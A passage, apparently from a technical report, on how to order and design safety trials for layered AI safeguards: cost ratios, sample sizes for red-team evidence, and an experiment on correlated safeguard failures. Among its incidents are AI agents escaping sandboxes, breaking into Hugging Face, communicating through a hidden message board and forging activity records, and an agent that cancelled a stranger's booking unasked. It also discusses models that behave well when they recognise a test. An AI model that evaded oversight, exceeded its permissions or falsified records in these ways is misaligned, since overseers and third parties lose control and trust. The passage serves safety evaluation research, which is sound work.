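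Shared preparation has a similar effect. *Discrete sequential search with group activities* covers diagnostic tasks whose place in the sequence matters because they belong to a common group activity. For example, the red team and the drill might both need a copy of the deployed system that takes 3 person-weeks to build. Whichever trial goes first will require building the copy, so the comparison should include only the remaining work, which is 7 person-weeks for the red team and 1 for the drill. Their ratios become 14 and 10, so the drill should now go first.

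Such complications make the best order much harder to find in general. *Sequential testing of complex systems* (Ünlüyurt, 2004) reviewed the problem for applications including manufacturing, telecommunications and artificial intelligence. The table shows the state of the problem in the 2025 follow-up. "NP-complete" here means that nobody knows a method that finds the best order quickly for every large case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

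| Problem | What researchers know |
|---|---|
| One refutation ends testing, results independent | The ratio rule is exact |
| The claim needs at least k of n premises, results independent | An efficient exact method exists |
| One refutation ends testing, results dependent | NP-complete, but a method exists that costs at most four times the minimum |
| Each trial has at most one direct prerequisite | An efficient exact method exists |
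| Trials have any pattern of prerequisites | NP-complete |
| Trials run in batches with a shared fixed cost | Methods can get as close to the minimum as desired |
| A trial's cost depends on the one before it | NP-complete |

Ordering trials can also be difficult when an argument has alternative supports. For example, the argument might need several premises, each of which holds if either of two lines of evidence is good. Efficient exact methods exist for arguments with these two levels. For deeper structures, the natural approach of settling one branch before moving to the next can cost arbitrarily more than another fixed order. Ünlüyurt notes that one published solution to the general problem was wrong.

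These results probably matter less to a safety team than they seem to, because the team has only a few trials to order. With ten trials, a computer can check all of the roughly 3.6 million possible orders. Estimating the probabilities is harder. If the results of the ten trials can depend on one another in any way, the team needs about a thousand estimates, one for the chance of passing each possible set of trials. Ünlüyurt also finds that applications with real data are quite rare, so the mathematics is much better established than the practical benefit.

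### Waiting and running in parallel

The ratio rule minimises the team's effort, but delay matters too. Suppose one person works on each trial, so the person-weeks above are also durations in weeks. Running the trials one at a time in the rule's order takes 12.61 weeks on average, and 17 if the system passes them all. If four people start all four trials at once and stop at the first refutation, testing takes 8.3 weeks on average and at most 10.

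Parallel testing takes more work than running the trials one at a time, because the team does work that an earlier refutation would have made unnecessary. If the team can halt the remaining trials as soon as one refutes the argument, parallel testing takes an average of 14.8 person-weeks, about 2.2 more than sequential testing, and finishes 4.3 weeks sooner. This is worthwhile if saving a week is worth more than about half a person-week of work. If the team has to commit the full work for every trial, the break-even point is about one person-week.

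Watt's *An Analytic Model for Colluding Processes* covers computer tasks of unpredictable length, any one of which can solve the whole problem. It shows that running them in parallel can take less time on average than running them in any serial order, even on one processor. A red team faces something similar if an attack may succeed on the first day or go nowhere for months. The team may be able to save time without extra staff by switching between attacks, so that one slow attempt doesn't hold up all the others.

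If outside testers need two months' notice, a developer should book them immediately and run the cheap trials while waiting.

### Cheap trials with little power

If a trial never raises a false alarm, its chance of refuting an assumption is the doubt about that assumption multiplied by the trial's power. The replay's 10% chance might come from 20% doubt and 50% power. If the developers had tuned the layers on the same logged attempts, the power might fall to 5% and the chance of refutation to 1%. The replay's ratio of cost to chance of refutation would then be 100, so it should run last even though it is the cheapest trial. Running it first would cost 13.77 on average, compared with 13.33 for running it last.

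This is a realistic worry for replays. The rule layer in Yang's study did far worse on dangerous actions that its developers hadn't worked with. According to Business Today, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident against its expanded monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they had broken into Hugging Face. The replay is good evidence that the new monitoring would have caught that incident, but weaker evidence about the next one, because agents in a recording can't change their tactics when the safeguards change.

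False alarms distort the order in the opposite direction. A cheap trial that fails many sound systems is likely to seem to refute the argument, so its ratio is low and it moves towards the front. The formula counts every early stop as a saving, even when the stop is a mistake. A team should therefore confirm a surprising failure before it cancels the remaining trials, especially if confirmation is cheap. Ünlüyurt describes two ways to account for such errors, which are to assign a penalty to a wrong verdict or to limit its probability. Some models also allow the tester to repeat a test once.

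### When a refutation leads to a repair

A developer who finds a fault will usually repair it and keep testing, which breaks the assumption that testing stops at the first refutation. Kumar and colleagues extend the inspection problem to allow rework. For a safety team, the effect of rework depends on what the repair does to earlier results.

If earlier passes still count after every repair, the team will eventually run all four trials, whatever order it chooses. The order therefore doesn't affect the cost of testing, though it may affect how much other work the team has to redo.

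Suppose instead that every repair invalidates every earlier pass, and that repairs always work and never create new faults. If trial 1 comes before trial 2, the team will have to repeat trial 1 with probability r₂, which adds r₂c₁ to the average cost. The opposite order adds r₁c₂. Trial 1 should go first if r₂c₁ is smaller than r₁c₂, which is the ratio rule again, but for a different reason. Cheap trials go early because repeating them takes less work, and trials that are likely to fail go early because there is less to repeat when they do. In the example, repeats take an average of 2.2 person-weeks in the rule's order and 3.84 in the cheapest-first order.

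The rule fails when some repairs invalidate more results than others. After a failed drill, for instance, a developer might only need to retrain the people on duty, which leaves the other results intact. But if the audit finds a bypass, the developer may have to reroute the alerts and run the drill again. The drill should then come last, even though its ratio is lower than the audit's. Barrett and colleagues' advice to look early for faults that would force wide changes makes most sense here.

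A repair may also fail or fix only part of the problem. In early July 2026, agents at OpenAI caused an outage in Artifactory, the internal service they had been using as a message board. OpenAI later reported that its security team blocked a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and that cybersecurity evaluations then resumed. The company recognised the wider implications of the message board only afterwards. The agents broke into Hugging Face later that month.

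Rerunning old trials is the usual way to check that safeguards still work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes regression testing, in which the company checks that its safeguards still stop the jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) found in earlier rounds. These checks are probably cheap, but they only test the safeguards against known attacks.

Outside reviewers can't always repeat their own trials. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review in 2026. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Until someone reruns the trial, outsiders can rely only on the developer's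 claim that the repair works.

### OpenAI's staged restart in August 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported that the company was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its behaviour. In the meantime, OpenAI was doing smaller training runs and evaluations to assess how models behaved, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

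OpenAI gave two main reasons for the new measures: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its risk framework. A model at this level can, with suitable tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI stressed that the measures were also part of a broader tightening of standards as models became more capable.

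OpenAI was concerned that developing and testing a capable model can itself be dangerous, and it did not list saving money on tests among its reasons. It said that meeting the new security standards had brought great cost and delays to its research, and it estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

The ratio rule can include this danger. Suppose that a trial does damage D whenever it exposes a fault. Its average cost is then its price plus r × D, so its ratio becomes

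price / r + D.

In the invented example, if the red team did damage worth 35 person-weeks whenever it succeeded, its ratio would rise from 20 to 55 and it would go last. Something similar happened at Hugging Face, where the evaluation caused the harm. A developer can therefore have good reason to start with small runs, even if they are less likely to expose a fault per person-week.

A fault that appears only in a more capable model won't show up in a smaller run, however carefully the team looks. In September, OpenAI acknowledged that new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability, and gave this as a reason it is hard to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Passing a small trial may justify the next step up in scale, but it is much weaker evidence about a run several steps larger.

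OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. *Path to Astra*, which announced the restart on 1 September, gives no results from the smaller runs and doesn't state which result would have kept the large run on hold. It reports that Astra behaved much better than an earlier model in several tests, but it doesn't connect those tests to the restart. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the smaller trials changed the decision or were just run while engineers finished the new controls. OpenAI was also still holding back some smaller experimental runs when it restarted the large one, so the sequence wasn't strictly from small to large.

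Three weeks later, an agent in a training run reached the internet through the DNS fault, and OpenAI paused training again. This doesn't show that the August trials were badly chosen, because the fault may not have existed then. During the second pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that they escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before resuming training on 1 October. At least some of those weaknesses had probably survived the August work, which suggests that the earlier trials had limited power to find weaknesses that agents actively trying to escape could exploit.

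## How much can end-to-end trials show on their own?

A team could avoid most of these choices by testing only the assembled system. In an end-to-end trial, the team sends harmful attempts at the system with every layer running as deployed and counts how many get through. The fraction that get through estimates the joint miss rate directly, so the team doesn't have to multiply the miss rates of individual layers.

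### The case for testing only the assembled system

End-to-end trials don't require the team to assume that layers fail independently. If layers B and C share a blind spot, some of the attempts that both miss will get through the whole system, and the team will count them even if nobody suspected the blind spot. End-to-end trials also spare the team from testing each combination of layers separately. A four-layer system has eleven groups of two or more layers, but the safety claim concerns only what gets past all four.

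End-to-end trials also test the system that users and attackers face. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) distinguish a model from a product (an application built on a model) and a system (the product plus its users, monitoring and staff). They want red teams to probe the "end-to-end stack", because a safe model can become dangerous once it has tools such as a payment service. Scale AI, where they work, compares this to household cleaners that are safe separately and dangerous when mixed. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) makes a similar argument about attackers, who look for the weakest point whether it lies in the AI or in ordinary software. A red team that tests only one of the two therefore doesn't imitate them properly.

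End-to-end trials can also reveal interactions that nobody thought to list. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an Australian who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking software didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the first person on the list. The user hadn't asked for that, and the agent couldn't restore the reservation when he objected. Separate tests of the model and the software could have missed this, because the model might never have encountered such a weakness and the software would have been tested without an agent looking for one.

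The people who make this case still support component trials. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) criticise the field in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* for concentrating on individual models, but they propose testing whole systems as well as models. Wang and colleagues also want developers to test safeguards separately.

It isn't always clear what counts as the whole system, either. Lu and Bengio point out that an agent with its own guardrails may be the entire system in one safety case and a component in another. If a team attacks A, B and C with nobody on duty to read the alerts, the trial is end-to-end for a claim about the filters but only a component trial for a claim that people will respond to alerts in time.

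### The rule of three

Suppose a team makes n independent attempts and none gets through. If the true joint miss rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is known as the rule of three. To show that the invented system meets its limit of 0.001, the team needs about 3,000 clean attempts. To confirm the 0.0001 that came from multiplying the miss rates, it needs about 30,000. A few hundred attempts on each layer were enough for the multiplication argument, so a team pays a high price for dropping the assumption of independence.

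A good system can fail such a strict trial. If its true joint miss rate is 0.0001, a tenth of the 0.001 bound, it still has a 26% chance of letting through at least one of 3,000 attempts. The team can allow some misses, but it then needs more attempts to support the same bound.

| Misses allowed | Attempts needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.0001 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.0005 |
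|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 92% | 31% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 97% | 39% |

The last column shows that a system that meets the limit with only a factor of two to spare will probably fail all three versions of the trial. The developer also has to choose a row before starting, because the 95% no longer holds if it keeps adding attempts until the result looks good.

The target depends on how often people attack the system. A developer that expects 100 serious attempts a year, and accepts a 1% chance that one of them succeeds, needs a joint miss rate of 0.0001. With 10,000 attempts a year, it needs 0.000001. Showing that would take about three million test attempts with no successes.

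### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation engineers reached this limit long before AI developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli consider a flight computer that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. A computer that just meets this requirement fails about once in ten billion hours. With ten copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114,000 years on average, and with 10,000 copies it would take about 114 years.

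Extrapolation doesn't make the method practical. Engineers can repair each fault as it appears, plot the falling failure rate, and project the trend forward. In one program that Butler and Finelli examine, the rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six stages of repair. On that trend, the engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear.

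Butler and Finelli also show why a long test without joint failures is weak evidence that versions of a program fail independently. Suppose three versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who therefore assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300. Butler and Finelli argue that engineers who can't assume independence have to measure joint failures directly, which isn't feasible at such low rates.

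*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) takes a similarly pessimistic view of what engineers can demonstrate about software. Littlewood's later paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, yet acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

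A simple calculation explains the pessimism. Suppose a team starts by treating every joint miss rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean attempts, the probability that the next n will also be clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or just over a half. The team can therefore reasonably expect about as many clean attempts again, but not a thousand times as many. It can justify a longer forecast only if it has other reasons to think the system is good.

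Unlike aircraft engineers, AI developers can often test a system faster than it would run in real use. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month could be tested to their standard in 16 days if each test takes a tenth of a second. A developer whose system rarely faces serious attacks might be in a similar position if all the layers are automatic, since human reviewers can't work thousands of times faster for a trial.

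### What Kaur infers from a clean result

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to AI and asks how far one result should move a reviewer's beliefs. Kaur compares two hypotheses: that the model produces harmful output at an unacceptable rate p, or at an acceptable rate, usually set at half of p. A clean run of n attempts multiplies the odds that the rate is unacceptable by

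[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

AdvBench is a widely used collection of 520 harmful prompts. If p is 0.01, a clean run on all of them multiplies the odds by about 0.07, which is strong evidence of safety. If p is 0.001, the factor is 0.77, which is very weak evidence. Cutting the odds tenfold takes 458 attempts if p is 0.01, 4,602 if it is 0.001 and 46,049 if it is 0.0001.

Kaur therefore concludes that safety benchmarks have some value. They can support claims about common harms, and a clean run puts an upper bound on the rate of even rare ones (0.57% for 520 attempts). But if a developer can run at most 100,000 attempts, no clean run can even halve the odds once p is below about 0.000014. For harms that rare, Kaur wants developers to stop enlarging their benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

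Kaur calculates that a clean run can be stronger evidence than a single failure. If an unacceptable system produces harmful outputs at a rate p of 0.01 per attempt, 520 attempts should produce about five, so seeing none is informative. The clean run then carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a failure. When p is below about 0.0013, a failure is the stronger evidence, and at 0.0001 it carries about 26 times as much.

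Kaur notes that one failure in 520 attempts favours the acceptable hypothesis when p is above about 0.0027, because an unacceptable system would have failed more often. When p is 0.01, a clean run and a single failure therefore both favour the acceptable hypothesis, though the clean run does so more strongly. p has to be between about 0.0013 and 0.0027 for a single failure to count against the system but less strongly than a clean run counts for it.

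The required number of attempts also depends on which hypotheses the team compares. For the invented system, cutting the odds of the higher miss rate tenfold takes 4,602 attempts if the team compares the limit of 0.001 with half the limit, but about 2,560 if it compares the limit with the 0.0001 that multiplication predicts. If the team fears that C misses half of what gets past A and B, the joint miss rate would be 0.0025, and comparing that with 0.0001 takes only about 960. A trial can be much smaller when it has to detect a specific large fault than when it has to distinguish a good system from a slightly better one.

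The evidence needed also depends on the stakes, and Kaur derives it from the loss a wrong release would cause and the prior odds that the system is unsafe. In the earlier deployment example, the developer needed a pass to multiply the odds in favour of the argument by about 1.76. With Kaur's hypotheses and p at 0.001, this takes about 1,140 clean attempts, or about 5,740 if the loss from a failed argument were ten times larger.

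All these numbers are below Kaur's ceiling of 100,000, which is only an assumption about budgets. For the invented system, running enough attempts is probably easier than making them suitable. The formulas hold only if the attempts are roughly independent and resemble those the system will meet in use.

### Attempts that resemble one another

Red teams usually produce thousands of attempts by varying a much smaller number of ideas. If B and C catch one version of an attack, they will probably catch the next version too, so the second attempt adds little. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

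1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of attempts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Suppose that the team's 3,000 attempts consist of 120 families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so the attempts are worth only about 880 independent ones and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 0.34%.

Kaur calls this correction a first approximation and recommends a fuller model, the beta-binomial, in which each family has its own miss rate. For the same 3,000 attempts, that model gives an upper bound of about 0.002. The simple correction is too pessimistic here, but under either method the clean run no longer supports the limit of 0.001.

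Developers rarely publish enough to make such a correction. The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reported that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. Kaur points out that the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't work out the rate per response, which is what users would experience.

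The runs were even less independent in the Hugging Face incident, where, according to Lu and Bengio, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. An evaluator who counted those runs as independent attempts would have greatly overstated the evidence. Runs can also be linked without communication. If a model recognises that it is being tested and decides to behave well throughout, all 3,000 results depend on that one decision.

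Even independent attempts may not represent the attacks seen in real use. Suppose one type of attack makes up 0.1% of the team's attempts but 30% of those in real use, and that 10% of these attacks get through. If the trial includes only three of them, there is a 73% chance that all three fail. In deployment, this type alone would produce a joint miss rate of 3%, thirty times the limit.

Kaur found signs of a mismatch in two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, whose prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. But those queries were a sample of ordinary use, and a benchmark of attacks ought to differ from that. To check whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks, researchers would need a large public collection of them, and Kaur doesn't know of one.

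### Opponents who adapt

An upper bound of 0.001 applies to a fixed mix of attempts. Someone who made 1,000 independent attempts from that mix against a system exactly at the limit would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. An opponent who learns from each refusal will probably need fewer attempts. Once an attack works, the opponent can repeat it until the developer closes the gap. This changes the mix, so the share of harmful attempts that get through may approach 100%, even though the layers haven't changed and the bound was correct for the trial.

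Wang and colleagues show that an attack success rate can be a poor measure of how vulnerable a system is. If a red team tries one attack that works and then stops, the success rate is 100%. If the team also tries 99 attacks that fail, the rate falls to 1%, although the system is just as vulnerable. According to Kaur's summary, Chouldechova and colleagues conclude in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that the conditions for validly comparing such rates between systems are rarely met.

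Red teams can also overstate the danger. For example, they may have unlimited attempts against a system whose developer would ban a real attacker after a few. Wang and colleagues ask testers to report how their skills, resources and test environment differ from those of real attackers.

Kaur accounts for adaptation by counting campaigns. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, choosing each in response to the last, they count as one attempt. An independent repetition needs a new operator who starts from scratch. Twenty campaigns without a success give an upper bound of about 14% on the chance that the next one succeeds, and this bound applies only to opponents similar to the testers. A bound of 0.1% would take about 3,000 campaigns, which is surely beyond any developer's budget.

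Campaigns may still be worth the effort. If a campaign breaks an unacceptable system 90% of the time (its power) and an acceptable one 10% of the time (its false alarm rate), then by the earlier formula for how much evidence a pass provides, a single clean campaign divides the odds that the system is unacceptable by nine. Kaur calculates that matching this with a benchmark would take about 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 0.001.

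Kaur chose those percentages for illustration, and real ones are difficult to obtain. To estimate power, Kaur suggests running the campaign against a reference model known to be capable of the harm. The estimate will be too high if the system under test behaves better whenever it recognises a trial. Finding out how often a campaign breaks an acceptable system is even harder, because someone first has to establish that the system is acceptable. Kaur regards the value of adaptive testing for rare harms as the most important open question about these results.

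### The problem of blame

Suppose the invented system fails its end-to-end trial. The safety argument rested on eight premises: the miss rates of A, B and C and the five composition assumptions. The failure shows that at least one premise is false, but not which. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem in 1906, when he argued that an experiment can test only a group of hypotheses, never one in isolation. The false premise could also be one about the trial itself, such as that it was scored correctly.

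In the deployment example, the team starts with doubts of 10% about independence, 4% about bypass and 1% about response. If an end-to-end trial fails, and it was equally likely to expose each fault, these doubts rise to 67%, 27% and 7%. Their order does not change, so the team learns that something is wrong but learns nothing new about which fault is more likely.

Good records reduce the problem. If B never received the harmful attempt, the assumption about paths is false. If C raised an alert and nobody read it for an hour, people responded too slowly. But if all three layers examined the attempt and let it through, the cause could be a shared weakness, a wrong miss rate or bad luck. The team will need narrower trials to find out which. Records also aren't always reliable. In the Hugging Face incident, agents developed ways to make an activity record show a different command from the one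 they had run. Lu and Bengio report that about 7% of the agents examined had tested this on a small scale.

A failure may also have several causes. Lu and Bengio's table of failure modes lists that incident under at least seven headings, including excessive permissions, weak authorisation checks and inadequate monitoring. A team that repaired only the first fault it found would have left the others in place.

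A clean end-to-end trial can justify using the system as it is, but it gives little assurance about what happens when one layer changes or breaks. Wang and colleagues recommend testing safeguards separately as well as together because one strong safeguard may cover a weakness in another. Suppose that A and B stop nothing and C misses 0.05% of attempts. The joint miss rate is then also 0.05%, so the safety claim is true, although the argument for it is false. If an attacker finds a way around C, everything gets through, whereas A and B would have held the miss rate to 0.5% if the argument were correct.

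### Cheap refutations

Most of these weaknesses matter less when a team wants to refute the argument. The developer shouldn't release a system that lets too much harm through, whichever premise is false. If one attempt reveals a route that works reliably, it matters little that the attempts were unrepresentative, because a real attacker could find the same route. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly describes red-teaming as effective at identifying vulnerabilities but liable to miss some.

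How much a single failure proves depends on the claim. One harmful attempt that avoids layer B refutes the premise that every path passes through every layer. But one miss in 3,000 attempts doesn't refute a joint miss rate of 0.001, because the team should expect about three misses at that rate. A developer can fairly point this out, and a reviewer should then ask whether the same attack works again. If it usually does, the average over 3,000 attempts no longer matters, because an attacker can use that attack at will.

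Even for claims about rates, refuting a bad system takes fewer attempts than confirming a good one. Suppose the team makes 800 independent attempts and rejects the safety claim if three or more get through. A system at the limit of 0.001 would fail this trial less than 5% of the time. If all the misses of A, B and C fell within the hardest tenth of attempts, the joint miss rate would be 0.01, and the system would fail about 99% of the time. Confirming that the rate is below 0.001 takes 3,000 attempts with no misses.

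Smaller faults are much harder to detect. At a joint miss rate of 0.0025, two and a half times the limit, the 800-attempt trial has only a 32% chance of refuting the claim.

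## Do trials of components predict what the assembled system does?

An end-to-end trial takes thousands of attempts to confirm a low joint miss rate, and a failure doesn't show which premise is false. Component trials test one layer at a time and largely avoid both problems. Whether they can replace end-to-end trials depends on how well the layers' separate results predict what the assembled system lets through.

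### The case for testing layers separately

Software engineers face the same choice when they test a program. Google Testing Blog (2020) recommends a pyramid of automated tests, with many small tests of single units at the base, some tests of units working together in the middle, and a few end-to-end tests at the top. It recommends few end-to-end tests because they are often slow, unreliable and hard to debug. Bender (2016), in *Testing on the Toilet*, agrees about these drawbacks but adds that end-to-end tests can catch bugs that appear only across the whole system.

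The argument for small tests also applies to safeguards. A team can run layer B on stored attempts without setting up a sandbox or assigning a reviewer, and if B misses too many, the team knows which layer to investigate.

Component trials also need fewer attempts than end-to-end trials. Suppose the team wants to show, with 95% confidence, that A misses at most 10% of attempts, B at most 5% and C at most 2%. If each layer stops everything in its trial, the team needs 29 attempts for A, 59 for B and 149 for C, or 237 in total. Each number is the smallest n for which (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 0.05, where p is the layer's maximum miss rate. To confirm the product of the three rates, 0.01%, an end-to-end trial needs about 30,000 attempts, none of which gets past all three layers.

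The comparison makes component trials look slightly better than they are. If A's true miss rate is 10%, it has only a 5% chance of stopping all 29 attempts. To have a 90% chance, it would have to miss fewer than 0.4%. A team with ordinary layers therefore has to allow some misses and run more attempts, though still far fewer than 30,000.

Confidence also falls when the team combines three 95% bounds. Each bound may be wrong 5% of the time, so if the trials are independent, all three may be right only about 86% of the time (0.95³). The team can restore 95% confidence overall by raising the confidence in each bound to 98.3%, which takes 39, 80 and 203 clean attempts, or 322 in total. This correction is stricter than necessary if the team only needs to bound the product, because one layer can slightly exceed its bound if another does better than its own.

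The assumption of independence is much harder to fix. Without it, the three trials show only that the joint miss rate is at most 2%, which is the bound from C alone. The attempts on A and B don't lower it. More attempts on each component would make the three figures more precise but wouldn't show whether the components' misses are independent.

### Three meanings of failing together

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) compared the results of component trials with what got through an assembled system. They argue that researchers have confused three quantities.

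- **Shared behaviours.** Testers attack each safeguard separately and compare the lists of harmful behaviours, meaning kinds of harmful request, that got past each one. The prompts that worked may be different.
- **Shared inputs.** Testers give every safeguard the same prompts and record which safeguards fail on each.
- **The assembled result.** Testers attack the whole system and count the behaviours that get through.

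An invented example shows why none of these determines another. Testers try several wordings of each harmful request against B and C separately, stopping at the first that works. They then run the successful wordings through both layers, and finally attack the two layers together.

| How B and C fail | Behaviours that get past both separately | Tested wordings that get past both | Behaviours that get past the assembled pair |
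|---|---|---|---|
| They fail on different behaviours | None | None | None |
| For every behaviour, one wording beats B and another beats C | All | None | None |
| The same, but an untried third wording beats both | All | None | All |
| For every behaviour, the same wording beats both | All | All | All |

Even knowing two of the quantities isn't enough to determine the third. The second and third rows have the same values in the first two columns, but the assembled pair stops everything in one and nothing in the other.

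### Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment

Alotaibi and Ahmed placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open-weight language model from 2023, and repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, a model of similar age and size that refuses harmful requests more readily. They chose Vicuna as the main target because it is the weaker model, and safeguards have to fail sometimes before anyone can measure whether their failures coincide.

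The first two safeguards are filters that look for odd text. The third is a guard model that classifies requests and answers as safe or harmful. The fourth and fifth are probes that read the target model's internal activity at different depths. The sixth is an added instruction that encourages refusals. The seventh alters several copies of each prompt and takes a majority vote among the answers. The filters and probes had thresholds that blocked 1% of a separate set of 805 ordinary instructions.

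Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each safeguard on 100 harmful behaviours. For each behaviour, they ran an automated search for a prompt that would get past the safeguard, and another language model judged whether the resulting answer was harmful. They repeated the search from new random starts, for a total of three runs per behaviour and 300 attempts per safeguard.

The judge gave a different verdict on the same response in 4.7% of repeated pairs, so Alotaibi and Ahmed collected five judgments of each response and used the majority verdict. One of them also labelled 618 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. Those labels changed many individual results but did not change the conclusion about pairs of safeguards.

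### Correlation without any safeguard

Some harmful behaviours are easier to draw out of a model than others, so two runs of the same test will tend to succeed on the same ones even if no safeguard is present. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this effect by correlating the three runs on unprotected Vicuna with one another, and found an average correlation of 0.62. The correlation between two safeguards' failures has to exceed that baseline before it is evidence about the safeguards.

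No pair's correlation was clearly above the baseline. The guard model stopped nearly everything, so the pairs that included it had little variation to correlate. Correlations among the other fifteen pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, which would look like strong evidence of shared weaknesses without the baseline. Five pairs exceeded the baseline, but by at most 0.026, and the three estimates behind the baseline differed from each other by up to 0.094.

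The safeguards still often fail together rather than independently, but the experiment can't attribute the overlap to any particular pairing. Depending on the method, differences in difficulty between the behaviours account for 71% or 83% of the average correlation, much as Eckhardt and Lee's model of software versions would predict.

On Llama-2 the comparison was inconclusive. The unprotected model gave harmful answers to only about 15 of the 100 behaviours, and the three baseline estimates ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. After two runs, no pair seemed to exceed the baseline there either, but after the third the data no longer supported that conclusion, so a team that repeats its baseline only once can easily be misled.

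Four of the seven safeguards blocked almost nothing in the shared-input test, which is a different problem. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave each safeguard the same 800 prompts. One text filter and one probe blocked none, the other filter blocked 7, and the other probe blocked 30. Because the first two blocked nothing, they had a correlation of 1 with each other and with the unprotected model. The correlations of all four reflected how little they blocked. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the unprotected model in every shared-input test, which would expose such layers immediately. They ran this test only once.

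### Composed estimates and the assembled system

A developer who has tested the safeguards separately can estimate the assembled result by counting the behaviours that got past all of them. This composed estimate is more careful than multiplying the safeguards' miss rates, because it tracks which behaviours each safeguard missed. The table compares it with direct tests of the assembled systems.

| System | Composed estimate | Measured | Best single safeguard |
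|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, all seven | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Vicuna, six without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Vicuna, the two text filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Vicuna, the two probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Vicuna, one probe and the instruction | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Vicuna, one filter and the majority vote | 59% | 66% | 65% |
| Llama-2, all seven | 0.3% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Llama-2, six without the guard model | 1.3% | 6.3% | 5.3% |

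With the guard model in place, so little gets through that the comparison can't detect a difference. In all the other systems, the composed estimate was too low by a statistically significant amount. It predicted that the six Vicuna safeguards together would let through 17 percentage points less than the best one alone, but they let through only 7 points less. No pair of safeguards did better than the stronger of the two alone.

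Multiplying the six separate rates would give about 14%, a quarter of the measured figure. The unprotected model refused or failed to help in 26% of attempts, and each safeguard's rate includes that share, so multiplying the rates counts those refusals and failures six times.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between estimate and measurement to interactions between safeguards. For the pairs, however, the luck of the search could explain it. Suppose a developer mistook two runs on unprotected Vicuna for tests of two safeguards. Each run succeeds on 74% of behaviours and their correlation is 0.62, so both succeed on

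0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67.

The developer would predict 67% for a system that lets through 74%, a gap of 7 points even though there are no safeguards to interact. The four real pairs had gaps of 6.7 to 8.7 points. A behaviour counts in the composed estimate only if the search succeeds in every separate run, but a real opponent needs only one success against the assembled system. Whichever explanation is right, the composed estimate is too optimistic to use as a forecast.

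An earlier round of this work had the opposite result. The composed estimate for the six safeguards without the guard model was 19%, but a direct attack on all six together got nothing through, because the search never found a prompt that satisfied all six at once. According to the write-up, this didn't prove that no such prompt existed. The revised study, with independently started searches and new thresholds, found the 57% in the table. A developer who relied on the earlier result would have been relying on a trial with very little power to detect such prompts.

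### False refusals

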